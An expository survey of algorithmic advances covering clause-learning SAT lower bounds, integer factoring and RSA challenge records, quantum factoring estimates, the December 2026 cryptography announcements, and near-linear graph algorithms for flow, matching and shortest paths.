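Researchers have proved strong lower bounds for clause learning itself, without assuming any hardness hypothesis. Every learned clause follows from earlier clauses by resolution, so when a basic clause-learning solver reports that a formula has no solution, its run contains a resolution proof of that. If every resolution proof for a formula is long, the solver must be slow on it, however well it chooses its guesses.

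The classic example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. The formula has a variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole. Some clauses put every pigeon in a hole, and the others prevent any two pigeons from sharing one. With 13 pigeons and 12 holes, that makes 156 variables and 949 clauses. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of any resolution proof grows exponentially with n. Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi later showed that a proof needs at least 2^(n/20) clauses when n is large enough. For 1,000 holes, that is about 10^15 clauses. The bound is almost useless for 20 holes, even though basic solvers struggle with about a dozen.

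A person can prove the principle by counting, and solvers can also avoid the limit by adding other kinds of reasoning. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that the proof becomes short if it can introduce new variables as abbreviations. The solver that won the 2023 competition also adds variables. Suppose a formula has six clauses that pair each of a, b and c with each of d and e: "a or d", "a or e", "b or d" and so on. The solver replaces them with five clauses that use a new variable x: "not x or a", "not x or b", "not x or c", "x or d" and "x or e". Repeating this shortens the formula, and the new variables allow shorter proofs.

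The 2026 winner instead looked for symmetries. Pigeons are interchangeable, so a solver that detects this can check one arrangement and skip any others that only swap pigeons.

Parity constraints, which fix whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even, can also require exponentially long resolution proofs. Suppose x₁ must differ from x₂, x₂ from x₃, and x₁ from x₃. If we write true as 1 and false as 0, and use arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, each constraint becomes an equation in which two variables add up to 1. Adding all three equations cancels every variable and leaves the contradiction 0 = 1. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds such contradictions in polynomial time, but it only works on parity constraints.

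No comparable shortcut is known for random formulas. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that almost all random formulas with a fixed, large enough number of clauses per variable have no solution, but that proving this by resolution takes exponentially many steps, no matter how well a solver guesses or how fast its code is.

### Faster solvers with nearly the same guarantee

In 1999 the best proven upper bound for 3-SAT was about 1.334^n steps, from a randomised algorithm by Uwe Schöning. Twenty years later it was about 1.307^n. For 500 variables, this reduced the guaranteed number of steps from about 10^62 to about 10^58, which is still too many for any computer. Over the same two decades, the average number of formulas solved in the experiment by Fichte and colleagues rose from 53 with old solvers and hardware to 191 with new ones. The solvers in that experiment don't use the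 algorithms behind either bound, and nobody has proved comparable guarantees for those solvers. The October 2026 algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis don't help on any formula small enough to store.

As in linear programming, measured improvements are a better guide to the remaining room for improvement than worst-case bounds. If a new solver is five times faster on some formulas, the old one had room for at least a fivefold speedup on them. The specialised solvers showed that programs experts had been refining for decades could still be made faster, by anything from almost nothing to a factor of several hundred thousand, depending on the family of formulas.

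Nobody knows how much faster satisfiability solvers could become. The exponential lower bounds apply to resolution, and solvers that use other kinds of reasoning can avoid them, as they do on pigeonhole and parity formulas. For algorithms in general, the proven lower bounds for satisfiability are only about linear.

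## Integer factoring

Much of the internet's security depends on nobody having a fast algorithm for integer factoring, the problem of finding the primes that multiply to give a number. In the RSA cryptosystem, which dates from 1977, each user publishes a number N that is the product of two large secret primes. A typical N today has 2,048 bits, or 617 digits. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the user's private key. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) explains that RSA is secure only if such numbers are as hard to factor as people believe.

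### From trial division to the number field sieve

The simplest method is trial division, which divides N by the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on until one divides it exactly. The smallest prime factor of a composite N is at most √N, so trial division can take about 2^(n/2) divisions for a number of n bits. In *The Number Field Sieve*, Hill recommends looking for small factors first and using more demanding methods only if that fails. RSA keys have no small factors, because their two primes are about equally long.

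Pierre de Fermat's method factors N by writing it as a difference of two squares, x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y). To factor 1649, we start at 41, the first whole number above its square root, and subtract 1649 from the square of each successive number until the result is also a square. The 17th attempt gives 57² − 1649 = 1600 = 40², so 1649 = (57 − 40) × (57 + 40) = 17 × 97. When N is the product of two large primes that aren't unusually close together, this method is as impractical as trial division.

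In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik found that failed attempts can be combined into a successful one. The first three attempts for 1649 give:

- 41² − 1649 = 32 = 2⁵
- 42² − 1649 = 115 = 5 × 23
- 43² − 1649 = 200 = 2³ × 5²

None of these is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1649. Since 41 × 43 is 114 more than 1649, 1649 divides 114² − 80², which is 34 × 194. It divides neither 34 nor 194, so each of them is divisible by one of its prime factors. Euclid's method quickly finds that the greatest common divisor of 34 and 1649 is 17.

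For a larger N, a program collects many results like 32 and 200 that have only small prime factors. A product of these results is a square if every prime appears in it an even number of times. The program therefore records which primes appear an odd number of times in each result, then uses Gaussian elimination, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, to find a set of results whose product is a square. Such a set must exist once there are more results than small primes. The set doesn't always give a factor of N, but for an RSA number it does at least half the time.

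Carl Pomerance's 1981 quadratic sieve finds values of x² − N that have only small prime factors, without dividing each value by every small prime. Because 5 divides 42² − 1649, it also divides 47² − 1649, 52² − 1649 and so on, so the program can mark every fifth entry in a list. But these values have about half as many digits as N, and large numbers rarely have only small factors. Only about one 256-bit number in 31 million has no prime factor above 32 bits, compared with one 128-bit number in 200. Two random 128-bit numbers both qualify about once in 41,000 tries, so finding two suitable 128-bit numbers is much easier than finding one suitable 256-bit number.

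The number field sieve, which grew out of a 1988 proposal by John Pollard, uses this fact. It first writes N as the value of a polynomial. The digits of 1649, for example, give f(x) = x³ + 6x² + 4x + 9, with f(10) = 1649. The method then does arithmetic with a root of f, a number α for which f(α) = 0. Replacing α with 10 turns any equation between polynomials in α into a statement about remainders after division by 1649, because f(10) leaves no remainder.

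The program looks for whole numbers a and b such that both a − 10b and a³ + 6a²b + 4ab² + 9b³ have only small prime factors. For a = 1 and b = 1, the two numbers are −9 and 20, which both qualify. The second number's factors correspond to how a − bα factors in the arithmetic of α. Given enough such pairs, the program can multiply some of them together to get a square both in the ordinary integers and in the arithmetic of α, which gives a difference of squares that N divides.

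### What the formulas predict

In both sieves, allowing larger primes makes suitable numbers more common, but the program must then collect more of them. The best balance gives the formulas below, where ln is the natural logarithm. The figures ignore constant factors and a correction to the exponent that becomes relatively small as N grows.

| Method | Steps | 512-bit N | 2,048-bit N |
|---|---|---|---|
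| Trial division | √N | 10^77 | 2 × 10^308 |
| Quadratic sieve | e^((ln N)^(1/2) · (ln ln N)^(1/2)) | 7 × 10^19 | 10^44 |
| Number field sieve | e^(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)) | 2 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^35 |

The number field sieve needs about a quarter as many steps as the quadratic sieve to factor a 512-bit number, and about 800 million times fewer to factor a 2,048-bit number. Neither running-time formula is a proven upper bound, because both assume that the numbers in the sieve have small factors as often as random numbers of the same size do.

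The formulas are much better for comparing sizes of N than for predicting running times. For the 829-bit number RSA-250, the number field sieve's formula gives about 21 million years at a billion steps a second. The actual computation took 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core working for a year).

### The records

A company co-founded by RSA's inventors published a list of challenge numbers in 1991. John D. Cook warns in *New RSA number factored* that the numbers' names are confusing, because some give the length in digits and others in bits. All the factorizations below used the number field sieve.

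| Number | Bits | Date | Computing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-155 | 512 | August 1999 | about 36 processor-years for the sieving |
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 | almost 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-240 | 795 | December 2019 | about 1,000 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | about 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | expected to be about three times RSA-250 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | about 6.7 times RSA-250, by the formula |

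The effort figure for RSA-768 comes from *Integer factorization records* and refers to a 2.2 GHz Opteron processor. The figures for RSA-240 and RSA-250 refer to a 2.1 GHz Xeon. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that sieving took about 2,450 of RSA-250's core-years and the linear algebra took the other 250, and that the work used tens of thousands of machines over a few months.

By the formula, RSA-240 should take 2.25 times as much work as RSA-768, but it took half as many core-years, so each core-year accomplished about 4.5 times as much work. The RSA-240 team estimated that better algorithms accounted for a factor of three to four and faster processors for a factor of 1.25 to 1.67. The algorithmic gains came from variants of the number field sieve and better choices of its settings, neither of which changes the formula.

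Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 in early September 2026. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, told Scientific American that this was "certainly feasible" and should take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250 (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*). Graphics processors and AI agents helped, according to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher then broke the record by factoring RSA-896 with Claude and idle graphics processors. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the year's records to faster engineering, not new mathematics.

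Graphics processors have also revived the quadratic sieve. In July 2026, Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* used them to factor RSA-155, apparently the largest number anyone has factored with that method.

None of this makes a 2,048-bit key practical to factor. By the formula, such a key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. Scaling up from the RSA-250 computation gives about 630 trillion core-years, or 630,000 years on a billion cores.

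### What RSA's security rests on

Nobody has proved a superlinear lower bound for factoring on a general computer, so the security of RSA rests on past failures to find a fast algorithm. If we take the 630 trillion core-years as about 4 × 10^31 processor cycles and the lower bound as 2,048 steps, a better algorithm for factoring a 2,048-bit number could be up to 2 × 10^28 times faster.

Factoring could be easy even if P ≠ NP, because it is probably not NP-complete. As a yes-or-no problem, factoring asks whether N has a factor between 2 and some limit k. The list of N's prime factors is a short, easily checked proof of either answer. If factoring were NP-complete, every problem in NP would therefore have short proofs of its "no" answers too, which most experts doubt. Breaking RSA could also be easier than factoring N, as Cook notes.

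Many skilled people have looked for faster ways to factor, and success would have been valuable, so their limited progress is evidence that the problem is hard. The formula for the number field sieve's running time has hardly changed since the early 1990s. A 1993 variant by Don Coppersmith lowers the constant in it from 1.923 to 1.902, which would make factoring a 2,048-bit number only about 2.4 times faster.

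One more advance like the number field sieve could be enough to break RSA. The quadratic sieve's formula contains the square root of ln N, which the number field sieve replaced with the cube root. If a new method used the fourth root, with the powers of ln N and ln ln N still adding up to 1 and the constant still 1.923, the formula would give about 5 × 10^22 steps for a 2,048-bit number. That is less than half of what the current formula gives for RSA-768. Antoine Joux achieved a fourth root for a related problem in cryptography in 2013, but nobody has done so for factoring.

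The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 don't speed up factoring. One can write the problem of factoring N as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula has at least as many variables as N has bits, and the new algorithms' exponent is only slightly smaller than the number of variables. The number field sieve is faster because its exponent grows roughly as the cube root of the number of bits.

### Quantum computers

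A quantum computer can factor integers in polynomial time with an algorithm Peter Shor discovered in 1994. This algorithm also ends with a difference of squares. For example, it can factor 21 using the powers of 2, which leave remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1 and then 2 again when divided by 21. The remainders repeat every six steps, so 2⁶ − 1 is divisible by 21. This equals (2³ − 1)(2³ + 1), or 7 × 9, and the greatest common divisors of 7 and 9 with 21 are 7 and 3.

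For a 2,048-bit number, the pattern can be far too long to list. A quantum computer can work on a combination of all the exponents at once, but measuring it directly would reveal only one random entry. Shor's algorithm applies a Fourier transform before measuring, which makes most of the possible outcomes cancel out and leaves those that reveal how often the pattern repeats. With schoolbook multiplication, the algorithm takes on the order of n³ operations for an n-bit number, or about 9 billion for 2,048 bits.

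The obstacle is building the quantum computer. Quantum bits, or qubits, make frequent errors, so it takes many noisy qubits to imitate one reliable one. In 2012 researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about a billion noisy qubits. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå lowered the estimate to 20 million, running for eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered it to less than a million, running for less than a week.

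The 2025 design assumes the same error rate as the 2019 one. It uses approximate arithmetic that needs fewer reliable qubits, and it stores idle qubits more compactly. In February 2026 the start-up Iceberg Quantum put the requirement below 100,000 physical qubits, using an error-correcting code that needs connections between distant qubits. Better algorithms and error correction have reduced the estimate about ten-thousandfold in fourteen years, although no one has yet built such a machine.

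Existing quantum computers are far from meeting these requirements. *Is RSA broken?* lists 21 as the largest number a quantum computer has factored with Shor's algorithm, and Cook says that even this involved cheating. No one has proved that an ordinary computer can't factor as quickly as a quantum one.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and aren't an immediate threat to the public. The companies say they promptly reported them to the US government.

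The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell how much faster the new methods are than the old ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. He said it concerned algorithms in use but posed no immediate threat. Three days before the companies' statement, the NSA and two other US agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

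RSA with 2,048-bit keys is apparently still secure. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the OpenAI and Anthropic findings don't compromise it. The report doesn't rule out a faster factoring method that is still too slow to break keys of that length. Bitcoin, whose price fell about 15% in a day, uses a different system based on elliptic curves. No public evidence shows that the findings can reveal Bitcoin wallets' private keys.

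Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, in the first half of 2027. They say that the new standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses of the old ones. That same week, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers considered it impractical. The US standards body NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. But nobody has proved a superlinear lower bound for breaking those standards either, and researchers have spent less time trying to break them than trying to factor large numbers.

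## Near-linear and almost-linear algorithms for graph problems since 2020

The best known algorithm for factoring integers takes far longer than the only proven lower bound. Several problems on graphs, or networks, were in a similar position for decades. Since 2020, researchers have found algorithms for them whose running times are close to the trivial lower bound, the time needed to read the graph.

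Reading a network with n points and m links takes on the order of m steps. A near-linear algorithm takes m times some power of log n steps. An almost-linear algorithm takes m^(1+o(1)) steps, which is m times a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of m.

The table shows how much room for improvement the older algorithms left on a network with 2^25 (about 34 million) points and three links per point, or about 10^8 links. The running times are for a computer that performs a billion steps a second, and they leave out constant factors, o(1) terms and, except in the last row, logarithms. At that speed, reading all the links would take 0.1 seconds.

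| Problem | Earlier upper bound | Time | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-cost flow | m + n^1.5 (2021) | 3 minutes | 1,900 |
| Largest matching | m√n (1980) | 10 minutes | 5,800 |
| Shortest paths, whole-number weights, some negative | m^(4/3) (2020) | 46 seconds | 460 |
| Shortest paths, real weights, some negative | mn (1950s) | 39 days | 34 million |
| Shortest paths, no negative weights | m + n log n (1987) | 0.9 seconds | 9 |

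### Maximum flow and minimum-cost flow

The maximum flow problem is to send as much as possible from one point in a network to another without exceeding any link's capacity. In minimum-cost flow, each link also has a cost per unit, and the aim is to deliver given amounts at the lowest total cost. Maximum flow is the special case in which every link has cost 0 except an added link from the destination back to the origin, which has cost −1 per unit.

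By the end of the 1990s, the best algorithms took about m^1.5 steps for maximum flow and mn for minimum-cost flow. In 2008 Samuel Daitch and Daniel Spielman used an interior-point method to solve minimum-cost flow in about m^1.5 steps too. *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (Chen, Kyng and colleagues, 2022) gave the first m^(1+o(1)) algorithm for both problems.

Their algorithm starts with any flow that delivers the right amounts and improves it by pushing goods around cycles. Suppose 10 tonnes go from A to B on a direct link that costs £5 a tonne, while a route through C costs £3 a tonne and can carry 6 tonnes. Pushing a tonne around the cycle from A to C to B and back to A cancels a tonne on the direct link, sends it through C instead, and saves £2. Doing this six times lowers the cost from £50 to £38, the minimum. A combination of such cycles can turn any flow into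 an optimal one, since both deliver the same amounts.

Filling a link completely too early can block better cycles later. The algorithm therefore combines the cost with an interior-point penalty, here for links that are nearly full or nearly empty, into a single score. If every link's minimum flow is zero, the score of a flow f is

Φ(f) = 20m·log(cost of f − lowest possible cost) + Σ [(spare capacity)^(−α) + (flow)^(−α)],

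where the sum covers all links and α is a small number, 1/(1000 log(mU)), with U the largest capacity. A binary search can supply the lowest possible cost, which the algorithm doesn't know at the start.

At each step, every link has a gain and a length. The gain is how fast the score falls as flow on the link increases, and the length grows as the flow nears one of the link's limits. The algorithm looks for a cycle with a high ratio of total gain to total length. (Chen and colleagues count gains as negative numbers, so they call this the minimum-ratio cycle.) It pushes a little flow around the cycle, then updates the gains and lengths. If each cycle's ratio is within a factor of m^o(1) of the best, m^(1+o(1)) steps bring the flow close to optimal, and a standard method then rounds it to an exact solution.

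The algorithm finds a good cycle using a spanning tree, a set of links that connects all the points without forming a cycle. Adding any other link to the tree creates exactly one cycle. Every cycle in the network is a sum of these tree cycles, because the extra stretches of tree cancel out. Suppose the best cycle has a gain of 12 and a length of 6, and is the sum of three tree cycles with a total length of 18. The three gains also add up to 12, so at least one tree cycle has a gain-to-length ratio of 12/18 or better, a third of the best cycle's 12/6. Tree cycles are good enough if the tree's detours aren't much longer than the links they replace, and a suitable random tree has short enough detours at least half the time.

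Building a new tree after every step would take on the order of m² operations in total. Chen and colleagues avoid this with a hierarchy of smaller and smaller networks. At each level, they merge groups of nearby points into single points, then delete most remaining links, keeping a short detour for each deleted one. If a deleted link belonged to a good cycle, either the link and its detour form a good cycle, or the original cycle can be rerouted along the detours without losing much. Few gains and lengths change significantly at each step, so the algorithm seldom has to rebuild the larger networks, and the average work per step is only m^o(1).

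Older interior-point methods for flow needed only about √m steps, but each took on the order of m operations. The new method takes many more steps, but each takes far fewer operations when m is large enough.

On the example network, however, the m^o(1) factor could cancel the whole gain. The hierarchy has up to √(log n) levels, with on the order of log n alternatives at each. Here log n is 25, so five levels with 25 alternatives each would require 25^5 trees, or about 9.8 million, while the m^1.5 bound exceeds linear time by a factor of only 10,000.

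The algorithm requires integer capacities and costs, and its running time grows with the number of digits in them, so it isn't strongly polynomial. The original version was randomized, and *A Deterministic Almost-Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum-Cost Flow* (2023) removed the randomness. In *A Simpler and Faster Min-Cost Flow Solver via Min-Ratio Cycles* (2026), Kyng, Meierhans and colleagues replaced part of the algorithm by extracting each cycle directly from a data structure that estimates distances.

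### A first practical flow solver

Schätzle, Meierhans and colleagues (2026) produced the first implementation of this approach in *A Practical Combinatorial Interior Point Method for Minimum-Cost Flow*. They considered a faithful version hopeless, so they replaced the hierarchy with a single tree of shortest paths. After trying each cycle, their program checks whether swapping a link into the tree would improve the tree. It also estimates the benefit of a cycle more accurately, which allows much larger steps. With these changes, the proof of almost-linear time no longer applies.

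They compared the program with two solvers from LEMON, a heavily optimised library of older methods, on 12 families of test networks. The program's running time grew at about the same rate as theirs on five families and more slowly on two. On one family of grids it grew as m^1.04, compared with m^1.48 for LEMON.

Although the program's running time grows more slowly than LEMON's, it can still be slower at a given size, and Schätzle and colleagues acknowledge that its constant factors are larger. If it took ten times as long as LEMON on some grid, at these growth rates it would match LEMON's running time on a grid with about 190 times as many links.

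### Matching

Edmonds's "good" algorithm of 1965 finds the largest matching in a network. A matching is a set of pairs of linked points in which no point appears twice. If every link runs between two groups of points, such as workers and jobs, the problem reduces to maximum flow, so the 2022 algorithm already solved it in almost-linear time. For other networks, the best bound in sparse cases was still the m√n that Silvio Micali and Vijay Vazirani published in 1980.

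Odd cycles cause the difficulty. Li, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Maximum Cardinality Matching in n^(2+o(1)) Time*, make two copies of each point, u and u′, and replace each link between u and v with one-way links from u to v′ and from v to u′. Flow enters at the first copies and leaves at the second, with at most one unit through each copy. In a triangle with points A, B and C, a flow can send one unit from A to B′, one from B to C′ and one from C to A′, for a total of three. This flow doesn't correspond to a matching, because it pairs A with both B and C. Li and colleagues therefore require the flow to be symmetric, so a flow that uses the link from A to B′ must also use the one from B to A′. The largest whole-number symmetric flow in the triangle is two, which corresponds to one pair.

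One can build a symmetric flow one suitable path at a time, but reading the whole network for each path takes O(mn) steps. A faster algorithm searches only a small sample of links. When the search gets stuck, the algorithm draws another link at random, favouring links likely to get past the obstruction. If the link doesn't help, the algorithm makes it less likely to be drawn again. The total is n^(2+o(1)) steps, which is almost linear for a network where most pairs of points are linked. On the example network, n² steps would take 13 days, compared with ten minutes under the 1980 bound.

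OpenAI released an m^(1+o(1)) algorithm for all networks on 6 October 2026, the day after Li and colleagues obtained their result. The algorithm also handles the generalisation in which each point must have a specified number of chosen links. The two methods appear unrelated, so Li and colleagues' human-written proof independently supports the almost-linear bound, but only for dense networks.

The algorithm was one of 372 results that OpenAI released that day. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that some had Lean certificates but that people had understood hardly any of the proofs. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, OpenAI had checked the papers to different degrees, and some of those without Lean versions could contain errors.

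### Shortest paths with negative weights

The weight of a link can be negative if using it earns more than it costs, for instance when a lorry carries a paid load on part of its journey. Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 algorithm repeatedly takes the unfinished point with the smallest known distance, treats that distance as final and updates the point's neighbours. This can fail when weights are negative. Suppose links from A to B and from A to C have weights 2 and 5, and a link from C to B has weight −4. Dijkstra's algorithm finishes B at distance 2, but the route through C has total weight 1.

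Assigning each point a number, called a potential, can fix this. Each link's weight increases by the potential of its starting point and decreases by that of its endpoint. If B has potential −4 and the others have 0, the three weights become 6, 5 and 0. Both routes from A to B become 4 longer, so the one through C is still shorter, and Dijkstra's algorithm can now find it. The difficulty is finding potentials that remove all the negative weights at once. None exist if some cycle has a negative total, since each trip around it shortens the route.

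The Bellman–Ford algorithm of the 1950s avoids the problem by checking every link up to n times, which takes O(mn) steps. *Negative-Weight Single-Source Shortest Paths in Near-linear Time* (Bernstein, Nanongkai and Wulff-Nilsen, 2022) gives a randomised algorithm that takes O(m·log⁸ n·log W) steps for whole-number weights no lower than −W. The algorithm removes a few links to split the network into pieces whose points are close together, finds potentials for the pieces, and then deals with the removed links. A shortest path usually crosses only a few of these links. The 2022 flow algorithm also solves this problem in almost-linear time, but the algorithm of Bernstein and colleagues needs only elementary tools.

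A near-linear bound can still be a weak guarantee. On the example network, log⁸ n is 25⁸, or about 150 billion, so even without the log W factor the bound is about 4,500 times larger than Bellman–Ford's. A follow-up paper, *Negative-Weight Single-Source Shortest Paths in Near-Linear Time* (Bringmann, Cassis and Fischer, 2023), reduced the number of logarithmic factors.

Both versions work through the digits of the weights, so they don't apply to arbitrary real numbers. For real weights, Bellman–Ford remained the fastest method until 2024, when Jeremy Fineman found an algorithm that runs in about mn^(8/9) time. *Bellman-Ford in Almost-Linear Time* (Hair, Li and colleagues, July 2026) lowered this to m^(1+o(1)).

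Their algorithm relies on paths with few negative links being easy to find. A mixture of Dijkstra's method and Bellman–Ford finds the shortest paths with at most h negative links in O(h(m + n log n)) steps. Hair and colleagues therefore add shortcut links that reduce the number of negative links on every shortest path by about a third per round, so at most 35 rounds reduce a million negative links to two. An earlier version of the idea could add on the order of m√n links in the first round, but they proved that m^(1+o(1)) are enough. Their algorithm uses randomness, and the o(1) term may again amount to a large factor at realistic sizes.

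### Faster than Dijkstra

On graphs with no negative weights, Dijkstra's algorithm takes O(m + n log n) steps. The log n factor comes from processing the points in order of distance, which amounts to sorting them. In 2024 Bernhard Haeupler and colleagues proved that Dijkstra's algorithm is optimal if the output must include that order. But the distances alone may be easier to compute. For example, if every other point is linked only to the source, reading the links gives all the distances without sorting.

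*Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds the shortest paths from one point to all others in O(m·(log n)^(2/3)) steps, for a network of n points and m one-way links. Dijkstra's algorithm maintains a frontier of points it has reached but not finished, which can contain a large share of the network. The new algorithm first runs k rounds of Bellman–Ford from the frontier, where k is about (log n)^(1/3). This finishes every point that is fewer than k links beyond the frontier on its shortest path. The shortest path to any remaining point passes through a frontier point that leads to at least k others. At most one in k of the points can be such a "pivot", and the algorithm only has to sort the pivots, and only roughly.

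It does this at about (log n)^(1/3) levels, each covering a narrower range of distances than the last. The k rounds at each level add up to about (log n)^(2/3) steps per point. Sorting takes about (log n)^(2/3) steps per pivot at each level, but at most one point in k is a pivot, so sorting also adds up to about (log n)^(2/3) steps per point.

On the example network, the new bound is only about 8% lower than Dijkstra's, even if both algorithms have the same constant factors. Because k rounds down to 2, up to half the points can still be pivots. If the network had more than about 3.3 links per point, Dijkstra's bound would be lower.

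In *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025) tested a C++ version on random networks, grids and US road maps. On their largest random networks, which were the same size as the example, the new algorithm took about 84 seconds and Dijkstra's took 22. If the new algorithm's constant factor is r times larger than Dijkstra's, it is faster only when n exceeds 2^(r³), which is 256 for r = 2 but about 4 × 10^37 for r = 5. Castro and colleagues estimate that their version would need more than 10^67 points to be faster.

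They also found a small mistake in the original paper, which states that separate branches of the calculation never handle the same point. Separate branches can handle the same point if an outdated distance stays in the queue. Deleting each point from the queue once it is finished fixes this, and Duan's team confirmed both the mistake and the correction.

Duan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm*, reduced the running time to O(n√(log n · log log n)) for networks where m is proportional to n. In November, Grishin and Zabokritskiy (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Directed SSSP in Sparse and Intermediate-Density Graphs*, lowered the power of log log n from 1/2 to 1/4. At the example's size, this would make the algorithm about 1.5 times faster if the constants are equal.

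All these algorithms only add and compare weights, so they work for any real numbers. Algorithms that also use the digits of whole-number weights had less room to improve, because Mikkel Thorup had already given a linear-time one for two-way links in 1999 and one that takes O(m + n log log n) steps for one-way links in 2004.

In November, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, 2026) gave an algorithm for real weights and two-way links that takes an expected O(m + n log log log n) steps. It uses the fact that a short route to a known point works in both directions, so the route's length limits how much the distances of nearby points can differ. The triple logarithm is below 3 for every n below 2^256. If the example's links ran both ways, the bound would be about 170 million steps, compared with 940 million for Dijkstra's algorithm and 100 million for reading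 the links, again ignoring constant factors.

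## Problems that turned out easier than experts believed

Shortest paths can be found in less time than it takes to sort points by distance, which had looked like a limit. Kolmogorov conjectured that integer multiplication requires quadratic time, and he was wrong. For several other problems, an algorithm beat a bound that experts had conjectured to be the best possible or had failed to improve for decades. Some of these algorithms use algebraic structure that nobody had known how to exploit. Others represent the problem differently, reuse memory that is already full, or replace random choices with fixed ones.

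### Hidden algebraic structure

The graph isomorphism problem is to decide whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Programs usually solve it quickly in practice, and most experts doubted that it was NP-complete. But the best proven bound for n points, which László Babai and Eugene Luks published in 1983, stayed at 2^O(√(n log n)) steps for 32 years. In 2015 Babai announced a quasi-polynomial algorithm, meaning one that takes 2^O((log n)^c) steps for some constant c. Harald Helfgott found a mistake in the proof in 2017, and Babai soon corrected it. Helfgott also showed that c can be 3.

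Luks's method uses group theory, the algebra of symmetry, to split the possible renamings of the points into ever smaller sets. It gets stuck when these renamings include every reordering of some large collection of parts. Babai proved that a program can then either confirm that the reorderings are true symmetries of the network and deal with them all at once, or find an irregularity that breaks the problem into much smaller ones. If the hidden constants are one, the new bound is lower than the old one only for networks with more than about 6 million points.

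A discrete logarithm is the exponent x in an equation g^x = h, in a finite number system where powers are easy to compute but exponents are hard to recover. Some cryptosystems used number systems of small characteristic, whose elements are polynomials with coefficients modulo a small prime such as 2 or 3. From 1984, the best method for these took time exponential in roughly the cube root of the number of bits, as the number field sieve does. In 2013 Joux reduced the cube root to a fourth root, and a few months later he, Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry and Emmanuel Thomé found a method that takes about n^O(log n) steps for n bits.

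Like the sieves for factoring, these methods need a supply of elements that split into small factors. The older ones tried many elements and kept those that split, while the new ones start from an expression that always does. Modulo 5, for example, x⁵ − x equals x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4), and substituting other expressions for x produces many more such products. In 2014 Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel used about six core-years to break a system designed to withstand 2^128 steps. Nobody has found a comparable method for arithmetic modulo a large prime.

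SIKE, an encryption system meant to resist quantum computers, was broken even faster. Its design dated from 2011, and its secret key was a route between two elliptic curves. In July 2022 it reached the fourth round of NIST's competition for new standards. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. SIKE's users had to publish where the secret route sent certain points, and the attack used a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani about pairs of curves to reconstruct the route from this extra information. The attack doesn't work without that information, so the general problem of finding routes between curves may still be hard.

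### A change of representation

In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni gave an algorithm for Subset Sum, the problem of choosing some of n given numbers that add up to a target. They split the numbers into two halves, listed the 2^(n/2) possible sums of each half, and looked for one sum from each list that together reach the target. *Subset Sum in Time 2^{n/2}/poly(n)* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) reduced the 2^(n/2) running time by a factor of slightly more than √n, and called an exponential saving a major goal of the field. As late as August 2026, *Quantum Algorithms for Subset SUM and k-SUM* (2026) still gave 2^(n/2) as the record. Researchers were trying to beat the bound, so it lasted more because their attempts failed than because they firmly believed it was optimal.

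In 2010, Nick Howgrave-Graham and Antoine Joux showed that an algorithm using two lists can solve subset sum on random inputs in fewer than 2^(n/2) steps. There was reason to think this was impossible, because pairs of entries from the two lists have to cover all 2^n subsets, so at least one list must have 2^(n/2) entries or more. Their method makes the lists even longer but generates only a small part of each.

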